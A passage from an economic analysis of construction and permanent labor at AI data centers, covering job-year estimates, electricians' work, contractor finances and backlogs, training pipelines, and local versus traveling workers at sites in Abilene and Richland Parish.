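CSIS's ratio of 5 job-years per megawatt is hard to reconcile with the facility budget. It implies 5,000 job-years for a 1 GW site. If each costs $150,000 in wages, benefits and payroll taxes, labor comes to $0.75 billion, which is 6% of Epoch AI's $12 billion facility cost, or 5% of the $14 billion in its 2025 estimate. The top-down estimate in the previous section put labor at $1.85 billion to $3.5 billion, and Connell's trade article put it at more than 60% of the whole initial investment.

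A ratio that is too low would explain much of the gap. The gap also depends on the price of a job-year. At Connell's rate of about $120 an hour, overhead included, a job-year of 2,000 hours costs $240,000. The table shows labor cost for a 1 GW site at both prices, using 12 job-years per megawatt for Abilene, the middle of the rough range.

| Job-years per MW | At $150,000 each | At $240,000 each |
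|---|---|---|
| 5 (CSIS) | $0.75 billion (6% of facility cost) | $1.2 billion (10%) |
| 8 (Chmura's model) | $1.2 billion (10%) | $1.9 billion (16%) |
| 12 (Abilene, rough) | $1.8 billion (15%) | $2.9 billion (24%) |

At $150,000 per job-year, the Abilene row almost exactly matches the low case of the top-down estimate. The high case would require 23 job-years per megawatt at that rate. At $240,000 it would require only 15, but that rate includes overhead, which the top-down estimate left out of labor cost. The headcounts therefore support the low case, in which workers on a 1 GW site receive about $1.3 billion in wages.

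Off-site labor explains some of the remaining difference. CSIS counts only on-site work, while a contractor may well count its own workshop staff as labor. Rosendin, the main electrical contractor at Abilene, made 60% of the electrical infrastructure through a subsidiary in McKinney, Texas. Its own crew in Abilene peaked at about 1,800, according to the trade journalist Bernstein's *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (2026). That is a fifth of the site's peak headcount, close to the electricians' share in CSIS's ratio. The 30% to 40% in the SemiAnalysis article may describe sites where less of the work is done in factories.

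Budgets and headcounts also cover different things. KPMG's construction cost per megawatt leaves out substations, fiber connections and the fit-out of the server halls, which the tenant pays for. The people who do this work may still count toward the same headcount. Dividing a full headcount by a narrow budget makes labor's share look too big, and dividing CSIS's 5 job-years by a wide budget makes it look too small.

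Even at $240,000 per job-year, Connell's 60% would take 30 job-years per megawatt, more than twice the rough figure for Abilene.

### Permanent posts

Estimates of a data center's permanent staff are much lower than estimates of its construction workforce, and they vary less. Lightcast, a labor-market data company, reviewed several economic reports in *Data Centers and the Local Workforce* and found 1,000 to 10,000 construction workers per project and 50 to 400 permanent staff. The permanent staff are mostly technicians, mechanics, security guards and engineers who look after power and cooling. They work in shifts around the clock.

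| Site | Construction workers | Permanent posts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | over 1,300 at peak | over 300 | Bahar and Wright |
| Meta, El Paso, Texas | over 4,000 at peak | over 300 | Skinner |
| Meta, Louisiana | about 5,000 | about 500 | Quartz |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | 2,000 | up to 600 | Quartz |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 2,250 | 750 | Skinner |
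| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | 9,000 | 1,000 | Hunt and colleagues |

Of the permanent jobs, only those in Sarpy County already exist; the other figures are companies' expectations. Meta's El Paso project needs three times the peak crew of its Nebraska campus, but the company expects it to have about the same number of permanent staff, so the size of the construction workforce is a poor guide to how many jobs will remain.

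Some permanent jobs may not be at the data center itself. Revelio Labs' *Data Centers are Spreading the AI Boom Beyond Tech Hubs* (2026) separates on-premises jobs, such as maintenance and security, from sales, finance and engineering jobs that people can do from anywhere. Lightcast found that 10.2% of job advertisements for data-center technicians and engineers were for remote work in 2025, up from 6.7% in 2022. If a company announces 500 permanent jobs without saying where they are, some could be in another state.

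Permanent posts can eventually supply as many job-years as construction. In the two-year example, the 150 permanent employees would do so after about fifteen years. At Abilene, 1,000 permanent posts would match the 11,000 construction job-years in eleven years, while 300 would take 37. These estimates assume that the owner keeps the building in use and does not automate the work.

### What happens when a build ends

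Work tapers off trade by trade. In the example, headcount falls from 2,000 in month 16 to 575 in month 21, and most of those who leave are electricians and pipefitters. Some stay in the area if another project is ready. Others go home or travel to the next site.

Building in phases can extend construction work at a site for years. Epoch AI estimates that a building at Abilene takes about sixteen months from land clearing to operation, but work on the whole site will last about three and a half years. Crews started the first two buildings in mid-2024 and six more in March 2025. Microsoft has since taken over an expansion that will hold 672 MW of computers, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. A state filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), listed a February 2026 start and an April 2027 completion for the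 expansion's first building. The last phase is due to finish in December 2027.

Rosendin and its partners are also building a 1 GW campus for Crusoe near Amarillo, and Justin Tinoco, Rosendin's president, expected to employ over 4,000 craft workers across West Texas. Electricians could move to Amarillo when a building in Abilene is finished, but the Amarillo campus is due for completion in August 2027, four months before Abilene. Rosendin had committed to 12.7 million square feet in West Texas and had 9.7 million under construction at the two sites. Building the remaining 3 million would take far fewer workers than the two campuses employ now.

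Michael Prado, a case manager at an Abilene homeless shelter, told Hunt and colleagues that he had received a handful of calls from people who had come to work on the data center and were stranded after being fired. The city also depends on the crews' spending. Its sales-tax revenue in 2025 was 40% above the average of the previous four years, according to Quartz, and much of that increase will probably disappear when the workers leave.

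### Jobs promised and jobs delivered

Few records allow a comparison of promises with results, and construction jobs are the hardest to check because contractors rarely publish headcounts after a project ends. At Abilene, the developers delivered more construction jobs than they had forecast.

Written commitments to permanent jobs are much smaller than the announcements. In Texas, 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers guaranteed 465 jobs, an average of about 14 per data center, according to *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers* (Cobler and Keemahill, 2026). About half of the agreements had no job requirement. The state's sales-tax exemption for large data centers requires 40 qualifying jobs and $500 million of investment over five years, according to Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group that wants to end the exemption.

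Abilene's agreement requires the developer to provide at least 57 permanent jobs. Each must offer at least 1,600 hours of work a year, pay at least 110% of the county's average manufacturing wage and come with health insurance. Quartz divided a peak crew of 4,000 by 57 to get 70 construction workers for each permanent job, and the later peak of 9,000 would give 158. The comparison is unfair to the project because 57 is the minimum, and the city's development corporation expected about 100 permanent jobs from the first phase alone.

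Estimates of permanent posts at the finished campus range from about 300, reported in Construction Owners in January 2026, to 1,000, given by Oracle's representatives in August. The higher figure may include workers that the lower one leaves out, such as contracted guards and cleaners, power plant operators, or staff for the expansion. Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings by September 2026, so the people working in them could already be counted, but neither Oracle nor the city has published a count.

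## Electricians and electrical contractors

Estimates of electricians' share of the work on a data-center site range from 18% to 40%, and at Abilene electricians made up about a fifth of the peak crew. Most are inside wiremen, the American union term for electricians who install wiring and equipment in buildings. Line workers, a separate trade, build the transmission lines and often much of the substation.

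### From the substation to the rack

Electricity usually reaches a large site at a high voltage, often 138,000 or 230,000 volts. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which allows thinner cable and loses less energy as heat. The servers run on a few hundred volts or less. Most of the electrical work consists of lowering the voltage in steps and keeping power flowing when equipment fails.

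At the substation, crews set the main transformers on concrete foundations, put up the steel that carries the incoming lines, and install the relays that detect faults and the breakers that cut the current. The transformers bring the power down to medium voltage, commonly 13,800 or 34,500 volts. Electricians then run cable to each building, mostly underground. They join and terminate the cable by hand, layer by layer, and a nick or dirt in the insulation can make a joint fail months later.

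Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again, typically to 480 or 415 volts, and feed the switchgear. Electricians bolt the switchgear sections together, tighten every connection to a specified force and wire the controls. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that carries the load briefly while the generators start. Electricians also connect the generators and their fuel pumps, alarms and starting controls.

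Backup requirements can multiply the equipment electricians install. If a hall needs four battery units to carry its load, an owner who wants one spare buys five, and an owner who wants two complete, separate systems buys eight, with two sets of cable and switchgear. Some owners of AI training sites accept less backup because a training run can resume from a saved copy after a power cut. The hours of work per megawatt therefore depend partly on how much outage risk the owner accepts.

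Inside the hall, electricians hang busways above the rows of racks that hold the servers. A busway is a metal casing with copper or aluminum bars inside. An electrician can clip a connection box onto it at almost any point, so moving a rack doesn't require pulling a new cable from a distant panel. Each rack commonly gets two separate power feeds. Other crews, often from the same contractor, install the fiber-optic cables that link the racks.

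Before switching anything on, electricians test the insulation of each cable and check the order of the phases, the separate currents that a large supply carries. Later, with heaters drawing power in place of the servers, they scan the joints with infrared cameras, since a loose connection heats up under load. Gaylor Electric, a contractor in Indianapolis, tests each installed component before handing over a site, according to *Opportunities and Obstacles in the AI Data Center Market*, an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M.

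### Why AI changes the electrical work

Chuck Goodrich, Gaylor's chief executive, told EC&M that racks once averaged 10 kilowatts but now exceed 50 kilowatts in AI halls. On a three-phase, 415-volt supply, a 10-kilowatt rack draws about 14 amps and a 50-kilowatt rack about 70. Miguel Garcia of Loenbro, a contractor in Colorado, projected racks above 300 kilowatts by 2026. At the same voltage, such a rack would draw more than 400 amps, about twice the rating of the main breaker in a typical American house.

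Heavier currents need thicker conductors, larger connection boxes and stronger supports, so each rack takes more electrical work than before, though each megawatt may not. One megawatt feeds a hundred 10-kilowatt racks but only twenty 50-kilowatt racks, which leaves fewer connections to make, and the transformers, switchgear and generators upstream carry the same load in both cases. Based on Turner & Townsend's cost shares, the electrical budget per megawatt hardly changes in buildings for dense AI chips. Liquid cooling adds some wiring for pumps and leak detectors.

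Most of the extra work comes from the size of the sites. Garcia described AI data centers as 200 MW or more, compared with 30 MW or more for large data centers a decade ago. If the hours per megawatt stayed the same, a 200 MW site would need nearly seven times as many electrician hours as a 30 MW site. Gaylor had more than 700 electricians on a single project in 2025.

People in the industry disagree about how easily workers can learn the job. Michael Magee, who studies the AI workforce at the Southern Alberta Institute of Technology in Canada, told EC&M that existing electrical skills had not transferred as directly as people assumed. Construction Executive, however, describes many newcomers learning core tasks. Both can be right, because a newcomer to a large site can help pull cable within weeks, but splicing medium-voltage cable or setting protective relays takes years to learn. A site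 cannot open without people who can do this specialized work.

### How contractors win and price the work

In 2025, an average of one in eight contractors answering ABC's monthly survey had a data-center contract, according to Construction Executive. The share was almost the same in the October 2026 survey, at 12%, although spending on data centers had nearly doubled in the meantime. The extra work seems to have gone largely to firms already in the market or to firms outside ABC. ABC represents builders of all kinds and most of its members are non-union, so the survey is a weak guide to electrical contractors in particular. Some of the largest electrical contractors working on data centers, such as Rosendin, employ union members.

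Owners in a hurry tend to negotiate with contractors they know instead of inviting open bids. IES Holdings (2026), a Houston-area contractor, credits the growth of its network-cabling business partly to existing customers returning with larger and more complex projects. Goodrich says a newcomer needs workshops to build assemblies off site, the capacity to meet fast schedules, and strict quality control. Large projects also commonly require a surety bond (an insurer's promise to pay if the contractor fails to finish), and insurers limit how much work they will guarantee for a small firm.

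Repeat business can also make a contractor dependent on a few customers. IES Holdings' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, lists this dependence as a risk.

Contracts differ mainly in who pays when the work takes longer than planned. Suppose an electrical contractor estimates $30 million for labor, $52 million for materials and equipment and $8 million for overhead, and adds $10 million for profit. Under a fixed-price contract, the owner pays $100 million regardless of the actual costs. If labor costs 20% more than planned, the contractor absorbs the extra $6 million and its profit falls to $4 million. Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the owner pays $106 million and the contractor still earns $10 million. Many contracts fall between the two, with the owner covering costs up to an agreed maximum.

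Cost-plus terms suit a project that starts before the drawings are finished, because nobody can yet estimate the hours. They also give the contractor less reason to resist overtime or higher wages. Paying for speed can make sense for the owner, because each day of delay can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in lost revenue and penalties, according to Garcia. At the $120 an hour that Connell's article implies, a hundred extra electricians working ten hours cost $120,000 a day. They could pay for themselves if each day they worked brought the opening forward by even half a day.

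Size also helps a contractor cover its payroll while it waits for payment. At the end of June 2026, customers owed IES $723 million in ordinary bills, about 53 days of revenue, and were holding back another $139 million until projects finished. But IES had also billed $358 million for work it had not yet done, while $120 million of the work it had done was still unbilled. On net, it had billed $237 million ahead of its work, more than double the figure nine months earlier, and it had no debt.

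### What a contractor's revenue pays for

IES took in $1.24 billion in the quarter to June 2026. About $73 of every $100 went to the cost of services, which covers field wages, materials and subcontractors. Selling and administration took another $13, leaving $14 of operating profit (profit before interest and tax).

The income statement does not separate wages from materials, but the company's headcount allows a rough estimate. IES had more than 11,000 employees. If each cost it $100,000 to $150,000 a year, including benefits and payroll taxes, payroll took $22 to $33 of every $100, counting office staff as well as crews. Materials, equipment, subcontractors and other costs took another $53 to $64. The payroll range is close to the 15% to 30% labor share assumed earlier for electrical work on a 1 GW site, but this is only a loose check because IES also wires houses and runs factories.

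Other contractors keep less of their revenue than IES. MYR Group, which wires buildings and builds power lines for utilities, spent about $86 of every $100 of revenue on direct costs in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *MYR Group posts record Q3 revenue of $1.26B* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing. Overhead took about $6.50, leaving roughly $7 of operating profit, half of IES's share. Utilities' power lines brought in 44% of MYR's revenue, so the two companies' margins reflect different work as well as different bargaining positions.

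IES's results by line of business give a better idea of what data centers pay. The table covers its financial year to September 2026 and comes from secwatch.observer's *IES Holdings posts record FY2026* (2026).

| IES business | Revenue | Change on the year | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications (network cabling) | $1.69 billion | +48% | $290 million | 17% |
| Infrastructure Solutions (factory-built equipment) | $827 million | +66% | $194 million | 24% |
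| Commercial & Industrial (wiring large buildings) | $800 million | +83% | $163 million | 20% |
| Residential | $1.22 billion | −7% | $40 million | 3% |

The four revenues add up to about 1% more than the company's total of $4.48 billion, so the summary contains a small error or omits an adjustment. The margins also exclude head-office costs. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between housing and the other three businesses, which IES says are all growing because of data-center demand. Communications revenue had already grown 47% the year before, to $1.14 billion (IES Holdings, 2025).

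None of the three segments serves only data centers. Communications also installs cabling in warehouses and high-tech factories, and Infrastructure Solutions includes Gulf Island, a steel fabricator that IES bought in January 2026. IES's data-center revenue is therefore less than the three segments' combined $3.3 billion.

Contractors keep some of what owners pay for speed as profit. In the quarter to June, revenue in IES's Commercial & Industrial segment rose by $126 million from a year earlier and operating income by $41 million, so about a third of the additional revenue became operating profit. IES attributed part of this to a few large, quick jobs at favorable margins, which may not recur.

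Part of the profit goes into new capacity. IES spent $19.5 million on a 176,000-square-foot factory in Abilene, the same city as the Stargate campus, and has added about a million square feet of production space in a year. Another part goes to shareholders. In October and November 2026, the boards of IES, MYR and EMCOR, another large contractor, authorized a combined $950 million of additional share buybacks. Shareholders can live anywhere, so this money isn't tied to the places where the crews work.

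### Backlog

A contractor's backlog, the work it has won but not yet done, is the best public sign of how long its crews will stay busy.

EMCOR's backlog was $18.57 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *EMCOR Q3 2026* (2026), a summary on a financial news site. A year earlier it was $12.61 billion (EMCOR, 2025). The backlog of Comfort Systems USA, mainly a cooling and plumbing contractor, grew by $3.8 billion in one quarter, and much of the increase came from data-center and technology clients, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Comfort Systems USA (FIX) Q3 2026* (2026). The last column of the table divides each backlog by the company's revenue in the same quarter.

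| Contractor | Quarter to | Revenue | Backlog | Growth in backlog | Months of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMCOR | September 2026 | $5.54 billion | $18.57 billion | 47% in a year | 10 |
| Comfort Systems | September 2026 | $3.77 billion | $17.81 billion | 90% in a year | 14 |
| MYR Group | September 2026 | $1.26 billion | $3.68 billion | 38% in a year | 9 |
| IES Holdings | June 2026 | $1.24 billion | $4.5 billion | 91% in nine months | 11 |

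Companies count backlog differently. IES includes $1.7 billion of letters of intent and signed agreements that it cannot legally enforce until work starts. Without them, its backlog would be $2.8 billion, or about seven months of work. EMCOR's 2025 figure includes only remaining performance obligations, a stricter accounting measure that IES also reports.

The totals also include a good deal of work besides data centers. 24/7 Wall St. describes EMCOR's backlog as largely electrical work in data centers and similar critical facilities, but the company's American electrical construction business brought in only a third of its revenue. EMCOR also installs heating and cooling systems and maintains buildings. The electrical business grew from $1.29 billion to $1.85 billion in a year.

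Quanta's data-center revenue is even harder to infer from its total revenue. Quanta Services (2026) reported $12.0 billion of revenue for the third quarter, about as much as the four companies in the table combined. Most of its business is building and maintaining power lines and other infrastructure for utilities, though in 2024 it bought Cupertino Electric, a contractor with a large data-center business.

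Wages also make up less than half of a backlog. If payroll is 22% to 33% of IES's revenue, its $4.5 billion backlog includes $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion in pay. Crews will earn that over roughly a year if customers do not cancel.

### Hiring halls, licenses and apprenticeships

A contractor that wins a large data-center contract may need several hundred electricians within months. How it finds them depends mostly on whether it has a union agreement.

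**Union contractors** normally hire through a hiring hall, where the local branch of the IBEW keeps lists of people available for work. When a contractor asks for electricians, the hall refers people in the order they signed the list, usually starting with those who have trained or worked in the area. Electricians from other branches can sign a second list. When a job ends, electricians return to the hall and sign again. The contractor can therefore expand and shrink its crew quickly without doing its own recruiting, and workers keep the same health and pension plans as they move between employers.

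**Non-union contractors** hire directly, through advertisements, staffing agencies and employee referrals. They set their own pay scales and often run their own training. Gaylor's in-house school has 800 apprentices across the country.

Obando (2026) reported in *‘It’s about taking care of people’* that contractors were also adding benefits on and off the jobsite to attract workers to data centers.

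The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers counts more than 800,000 members, but far fewer could work on a data center because the total includes retirees and many members work for utilities, manufacturers, railroads and broadcasters. The union and the National Electrical Contractors Association, which bargains with it, jointly train tens of thousands of apprentices at a time.

Hsu (2026) reports in *Union electricians welcome data center boom*, for the American public broadcaster NPR, that the boom has meant plenty of work and a lot of overtime for union members in construction. The boom has also put them at odds with communities trying to block new data centers.

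Licensing slows the movement of workers between states. The United States has no national electrician's license. Most states issue their own, but others, including New York and Illinois, leave licensing to cities and counties. Texas requires 8,000 hours of supervised work for a journeyman's license, which allows an electrician to work without direct supervision, and 12,000 hours for a master's license. Some states recognize each other's licenses, but elsewhere an experienced electrician may have to file new paperwork or take an exam. Contractors need licenses as well, and IES lists difficulty transferring or obtaining them among its business risks.

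An apprenticeship takes four to five years of paid work alongside classes. Apprentices do not need a full license, but they must work under someone who has one, so a site can add apprentices only as fast as it finds qualified electricians to supervise them.

The supply of electricians responds slowly to AI because training takes four or five years. Someone who started an apprenticeship in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would finish between November 2026 and late 2027. The first people who could have chosen the trade because of the AI boom are only now qualifying. If Gaylor's 800 apprentices are spread evenly over the program, 160 to 200 finish each year, before allowing for dropouts. At that rate, it would take about four years of graduates to staff one project of 700 electricians. In practice, though, apprentices do much of the work while they learn, and IES, for example, is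 training more teams from its commercial building business to work on data centers.

### Training pledges from technology companies

Technology companies have begun to pay for training because a shortage of electricians delays their own buildings. In the best-known pledge, Google promised money in 2025 to the electrical training ALLIANCE, the joint training body of the IBEW and the contractors' association. The pledge aims to give 100,000 existing electrical workers further training and recruit 30,000 apprentices by 2030.

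The pledge's courses for existing electricians can make them more useful on a data center, but they do not add anyone to the trade. Google's 30,000 apprentices would add about 6,000 electricians a year if all of them finished. That would fill about 7% of the roughly 81,000 openings for electricians that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects each year between 2024 and 2034, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation.

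It is too early for the pledge to have produced many qualified electricians, because an apprentice who started in the summer of 2025 will not finish until 2029 or 2030. For now, the useful evidence would be how many more apprentices training centers have enrolled than they would have without Google's money.

Google's managers have publicly stressed the number of vacancies. Tim Chadwick, who oversees the company's data-center operations in Ohio and Indiana, wrote that "hundreds of thousands" of skilled-trade jobs were open, as quoted by Fore (2026) in *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs*. That number covers many trades and industries, and it doesn't measure whether training is working. Fore also cites an estimate by the real-estate firm JLL that 2.1 million skilled-trade jobs could go unfilled by 2030. CSIS estimates that the country may need 140,000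 additional tradespeople for data centers and their power supply, one-fifteenth as many. A 2021 forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte and the Manufacturing Institute gave the same 2.1 million for unfilled factory jobs alone, so JLL's figure may have little to do with construction.

### How much of the growth in jobs comes from data centers?

Electrical contractors employ a little over a million people in the United States, roughly half of them electricians. Across all industries, BLS counted about 760,000 electrician jobs in 2022 and 820,000 in 2024. These counts don't separate out data-center work, because BLS classifies workers by occupation and by their employer's main business. An electrician at the Abilene data center and one rewiring a school fall into the same category. A worker who assembles power modules in a factory may count as a manufacturing employee, and crews who build transmission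 lines belong to a separate industry.

If 1 GW of computers takes $11 billion of building work and 12 job-years per megawatt, the rough figure from Abilene, then each $1 billion of construction spending supports about 1,100 job-years. October's annual rate of $105.2 billion in the Census figures would support roughly 115,000. Electricians' share would be 23,000 if they make up a fifth of the workforce, as at Abilene, and 46,000 at the top of the SemiAnalysis range, or 3% to 6% of the country's electricians. CSIS's lower ratios give fewer than 9,000.

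KPMG estimates that data-center spending roughly quadrupled between late 2022 and May 2026, so it was probably around $16 billion a year in late 2022. By the Abilene and SemiAnalysis ratios, the increase since then accounts for 20,000 to 39,000 electricians' jobs. The increase up to October 2025 would have supported only about 9,000 to 17,000 of these, and the increase up to 2024 must have supported fewer still. Electricians' jobs rose by nearly 60,000 between 2022 and 2024, so data centers explain less than a third of that rise, and probably much less.

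Data centers' share of the growth in electrician jobs is larger in the latest year. The growth in data-center spending between October 2025 and October 2026 would have required 11,000 to 22,000 more electricians. The trade added about 28,000 jobs a year between 2022 and 2024. If it had kept growing at that pace, data centers would account for two-fifths to four-fifths of the new jobs. This is an overestimate because part of the growth in spending reflects higher prices.

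Even a correct count of electricians on data centers would not measure how many jobs the data centers added, because some of those electricians would otherwise have wired houses or offices. IES's housing revenue fell 7% in the same year that its Communications revenue rose 48%. The company attributes the decline to fewer housing starts, which suggests that data centers replaced some of the work lost in a weak housing market as well as drawing workers away from other projects.

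## Local residents, commuters and traveling crews

Many of the electricians who build data centers live somewhere else. In northern Nevada, the local branch of the IBEW has 4,000 electricians at work from all over the country, and about 80% of them are on data centers, according to The Nevada Independent's *Have data center tax breaks helped Nevada's economy?*

The local share is the part of a project's payroll or purchases that goes to people and firms based in the area. The phrase "local jobs" is vaguer and can mean that the work is in the county, that the workers live there, or that they spend their pay there. For example, an electrician who lives in Alabama and works for a year on a Louisiana site spends some money in both states.

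American job statistics mostly describe where people work. The main county-level count of jobs and wages uses employers' unemployment insurance reports and assigns each job to the employer's location. If a contractor brings in 1,000 electricians from other states and reports them under a new branch office near the site, the county's job count rises by 1,000, even if no resident gets a job. If it reports them under its Houston office instead, the county's count doesn't change.

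The Census Bureau's household survey records where people live and work, but for counties with fewer than 65,000 people the Bureau publishes only five-year averages, so a two-year project barely shows up. Contractors' payroll records include home addresses and would show how many workers are local residents, commuters or members of traveling crews, but contractors rarely publish them.

### Calculating local payroll

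The basic formula is:

local payroll = on-site payroll × share of workers who are residents

Suppose a campus with 1 GW of computers pays $1.3 billion in wages over three years, the low estimate from earlier. The resident shares below are assumptions.

| Location | Resident share | Local payroll | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large metropolitan area | 75% | $975 million | $325 million |
| Rural county | 10% | $130 million | $43 million |

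Population explains most of the difference. About 5% of American employees work in construction. If 40% of residents have jobs, a rural county of 20,000 people has about 400 construction workers, while a metropolitan area of five million has about 100,000. The campus needs an average of 4,300 workers. Filling even 10% of those jobs with residents of the rural county would require every construction worker there, or people who left other jobs to join the site.

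The formula also assumes that residents and travelers earn the same. If residents mostly get entry-level jobs at $42,000 a year and the site average is $100,000, residents who make up 10% of the workers earn only about 4% of the payroll. The estimate of local payroll then falls from $130 million to about $55 million.

Traveling workers also spend money in the county. If each spent $20,000 a year there on rent, food and fuel, they would spend about $230 million over the whole build, more than residents earn on the site in either version of the example. But that money is revenue for shops and landlords, and much of it goes on to wholesalers and fuel companies elsewhere.

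### Richland Parish, Louisiana

Hyperion, Meta's largest data center, is going up on former farmland in Richland Parish, a Louisiana county of about 20,000 people. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos in small town* that a quarter of residents live below the poverty line. Meta announced a $10 billion project there in December 2024. By July 2026 it had committed more than $50 billion to a campus of nearly 10 million square feet with 5 GW of computing capacity, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

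The construction workforce at Meta's Louisiana data center has also exceeded early forecasts of 5,000, and the current forecast for the peak is 7,500. Goldman reported about 3,700 workers in March 2026. *Meta’s $250B Louisiana Data Center Is the Most Expensive in U.S* (Mahoney, 2026) reported more than 7,000 by July, or about one worker for every three residents. *This community college is training Louisiana residents for jobs at Meta's data* (WRKF, 2026) reported that local officials thought the number had passed 7,500 by September.

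No public data show how many of these workers lived in the parish before the project. In August 2026 the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, voted 3-1 against a judge's recommendation that Meta disclose exact job numbers and its expected energy use, according to Louisiana Radio Network (2026).

The judge had reasoned that the commission should be able to check the jobs data centers bring, since those jobs are why it speeds up their approvals, according to The Lens' *Meta's data center will be the biggest in the U.S*. Commissioner Jean-Paul Coussan said disclosure would scare off other businesses. The dispute was mainly about permanent jobs, so even if the commission had voted for disclosure, the public might still not have learned where the construction crews live.

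The resident share is probably low. On the assumptions above, the parish has about 400 construction workers, which is 5% of 7,500. The surrounding ten-parish region has 300,000 people and perhaps 6,000 construction workers, too few to staff the site at its peak even if all of them worked there.

Some residents have trained for the work. Louisiana Delta Community College, about 30 minutes away in Monroe, started two four-week courses, one for construction laborers and one for technicians who install fiber-optic cable. More than 100 people have finished since January 2026, and WRKF reported that all of them are working, many at the Meta site. Even if all of them worked there, they would make up less than 2% of the crew. An entry-level fiber technician earns $18 to $24 an hour. Shanae Williams, a nursing assistant who earned $16.25 an hour after more than a decade, hoped to start at $20 or more,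 a raise of at least 23%.

Meta has pledged $5 million in scholarships for graduates of the parish's high schools. At the full price of $3,698 a course, that would pay for about 1,350 places.

**Local firms.** Meta reported $875 million in contracts with Louisiana businesses in *One Year In* (2025) and more than $1.6 billion by July 2026 (Meta 2026). These totals are based on firms' addresses, which are a poor guide to where their workers live or where their materials come from. A Baton Rouge company is filling the site with crushed stone from its quarry in Missouri, according to *Meta brings mixed feelings to Richland*, an article from *The Advocate* reprinted by Richland Today.

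Several of the clearest gains are in Monroe, in the neighboring parish. A cleaning company there doubled its workforce, and Copeland Electric credited the project with a roughly 40% increase in hiring. Mayo Tours, a charter bus company, went from 40 coaches to 102, and its owner said most of its drivers on the site earn over $80,000 a year. Meta published the Mayo Tours example to promote the project, so it is unlikely to be typical.

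How food sellers fared depended on the contractors. Tim and Lindsey Allen opened a taco restaurant and won regular catering work from Mortenson, one of the three main contractors. Katie and Logan Stewart put more than $40,000 of savings into a food truck and at first filled 100 to 120 orders a day. Then DPR, another main contractor, brought in an out-of-state caterer to feed crews on the site, and the Stewarts' orders fell below 40. Meta told Goldman that its contractors needed a caterer able to serve thousands, and that local vendors supplied more than 600 meals a day, which was one for every six workers.

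**Housing.** Workers filled hotels and rentals, and developers and landowners built camps and RV parks. One 130-acre complex near the site was designed for 1,000 workers in modular buildings and 300 RVs. Another, in the village of Dunn, was planned for 550 workers. Two RV parks with up to 700 hookups between them were under construction on a dead-end road with eight houses. With one worker per RV, the four sites would house about 2,550 people, a third of the expected peak workforce.

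Rents rose as far away as Monroe. Erika James, who lives in a mobile-home park there with her husband and two children, told Goldman that her rent had gone up several times in six months. She received an eviction notice after paying one day late, and later a message that the park was not renewing any leases. A sign outside welcomed Meta workers. Her account is an example of how a family with no connection to the project can lose from it, though one tenant's experience can't establish how much rents rose overall.

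Some of the money reaches residents through the parish government, which collects sales tax on construction materials. Sales-tax revenue across the ten parishes rose by more than $40 million in 2025, to over $383 million, according to Red River Radio's *Even During Construction of Meta’s $50 Billion “Hyperion” for Emergence of Superintelligence* (2026). That is an increase of about 12%. Richland's school superintendent said teachers' annual bonuses rose from $10,000 to more than $50,000. These bonuses will probably shrink when building slows, because they depend on sales tax from construction materials.

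Residents also disagree about who benefits. Jesse Washington, the mayor of Delhi, the parish's second-largest town, told Mahoney that gains reach white residents before Black residents. Without published hiring data, nobody outside the companies can check whether this is true of jobs on the site.

### Daily allowances, camps and long commutes

Contractors usually pay workers from far away a per diem, a daily allowance for lodging and meals, on top of wages. Jason Magee, a mechanical contractor from Birmingham, Alabama, lived in an RV near the Meta site and expected to stay two or three years. He told *The Advocate* that the job paid well because of his "travel package".

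A living allowance of $120 a day, seven days a week, comes to $3,650 a month. A worker who pays $800 for an RV space and $900 for food would keep $1,950. American employers can generally pay the allowance tax-free only if the worker keeps a home elsewhere and expects the job to last a year or less, so it is normally taxable on a two-year posting.

Residents doing the same work usually don't get the allowance, so in this example a traveler costs the contractor about $44,000 more a year. That gives contractors a good reason to hire qualified residents when they can find them. They may still prefer travelers who have worked for them before and know the equipment, especially on a tight schedule.

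Worker camps relieve some of the pressure on rents, because workers housed in modular buildings aren't competing with families for apartments. But local shops lose business if the camp operator provides meals, a barbershop and a gym, and the camp's owner, who collects the rent, may live in another state. Small RV parks are more likely to belong to residents. Kayla Caskey opened 12 RV spaces on her family's land, about 25 minutes from the site, and quickly filled them. She accepts that the land may be empty again once construction ends.

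Commuters put little pressure on housing near the site and take most of their pay back to their home communities. Someone who drives in from Monroe counts as local if the boundary is the ten-parish region but not if it is Richland Parish, so a developer can report a higher local share by choosing a larger area. Crews at Hyperion work 12-hour shifts, so a worker who drives an hour each way has a 14-hour day.

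### Resident shares in other states

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit body, JLARC, concluded that most construction spending probably stays in the state because much of it goes to Virginia-based businesses. That finding is about where businesses are based, and a Virginia contractor can employ people who live in Maryland, West Virginia or Washington, D.C.

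A Minnesota House of Representatives handout drawing on JLARC's study reports that electrical workers stay in Virginia and move from project to project, and that demand had expanded their apprenticeship program from 300 to 500 people. That is plausible around the Virginia suburbs of Washington, where data centers have been going up for decades and an electrician can change sites without moving. Workers are much less likely to be able to stay this way in Richland Parish, which has one enormous project.

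For some data centers, Nevada collects data on the share of construction workers who are state residents, because its tax law sets a minimum, but it does not publish the figures.

### Rules meant to raise the local share

**Project labor agreements** are contracts that a project's owner or builder signs with unions to set pay, hiring and dispute rules before work starts. They can raise the share of local workers because contractors agree to hire through union halls, which usually give local workers priority. They can also set targets for hiring residents or apprentices. But when a hall runs out of local members, it sends travelers, as in northern Nevada.

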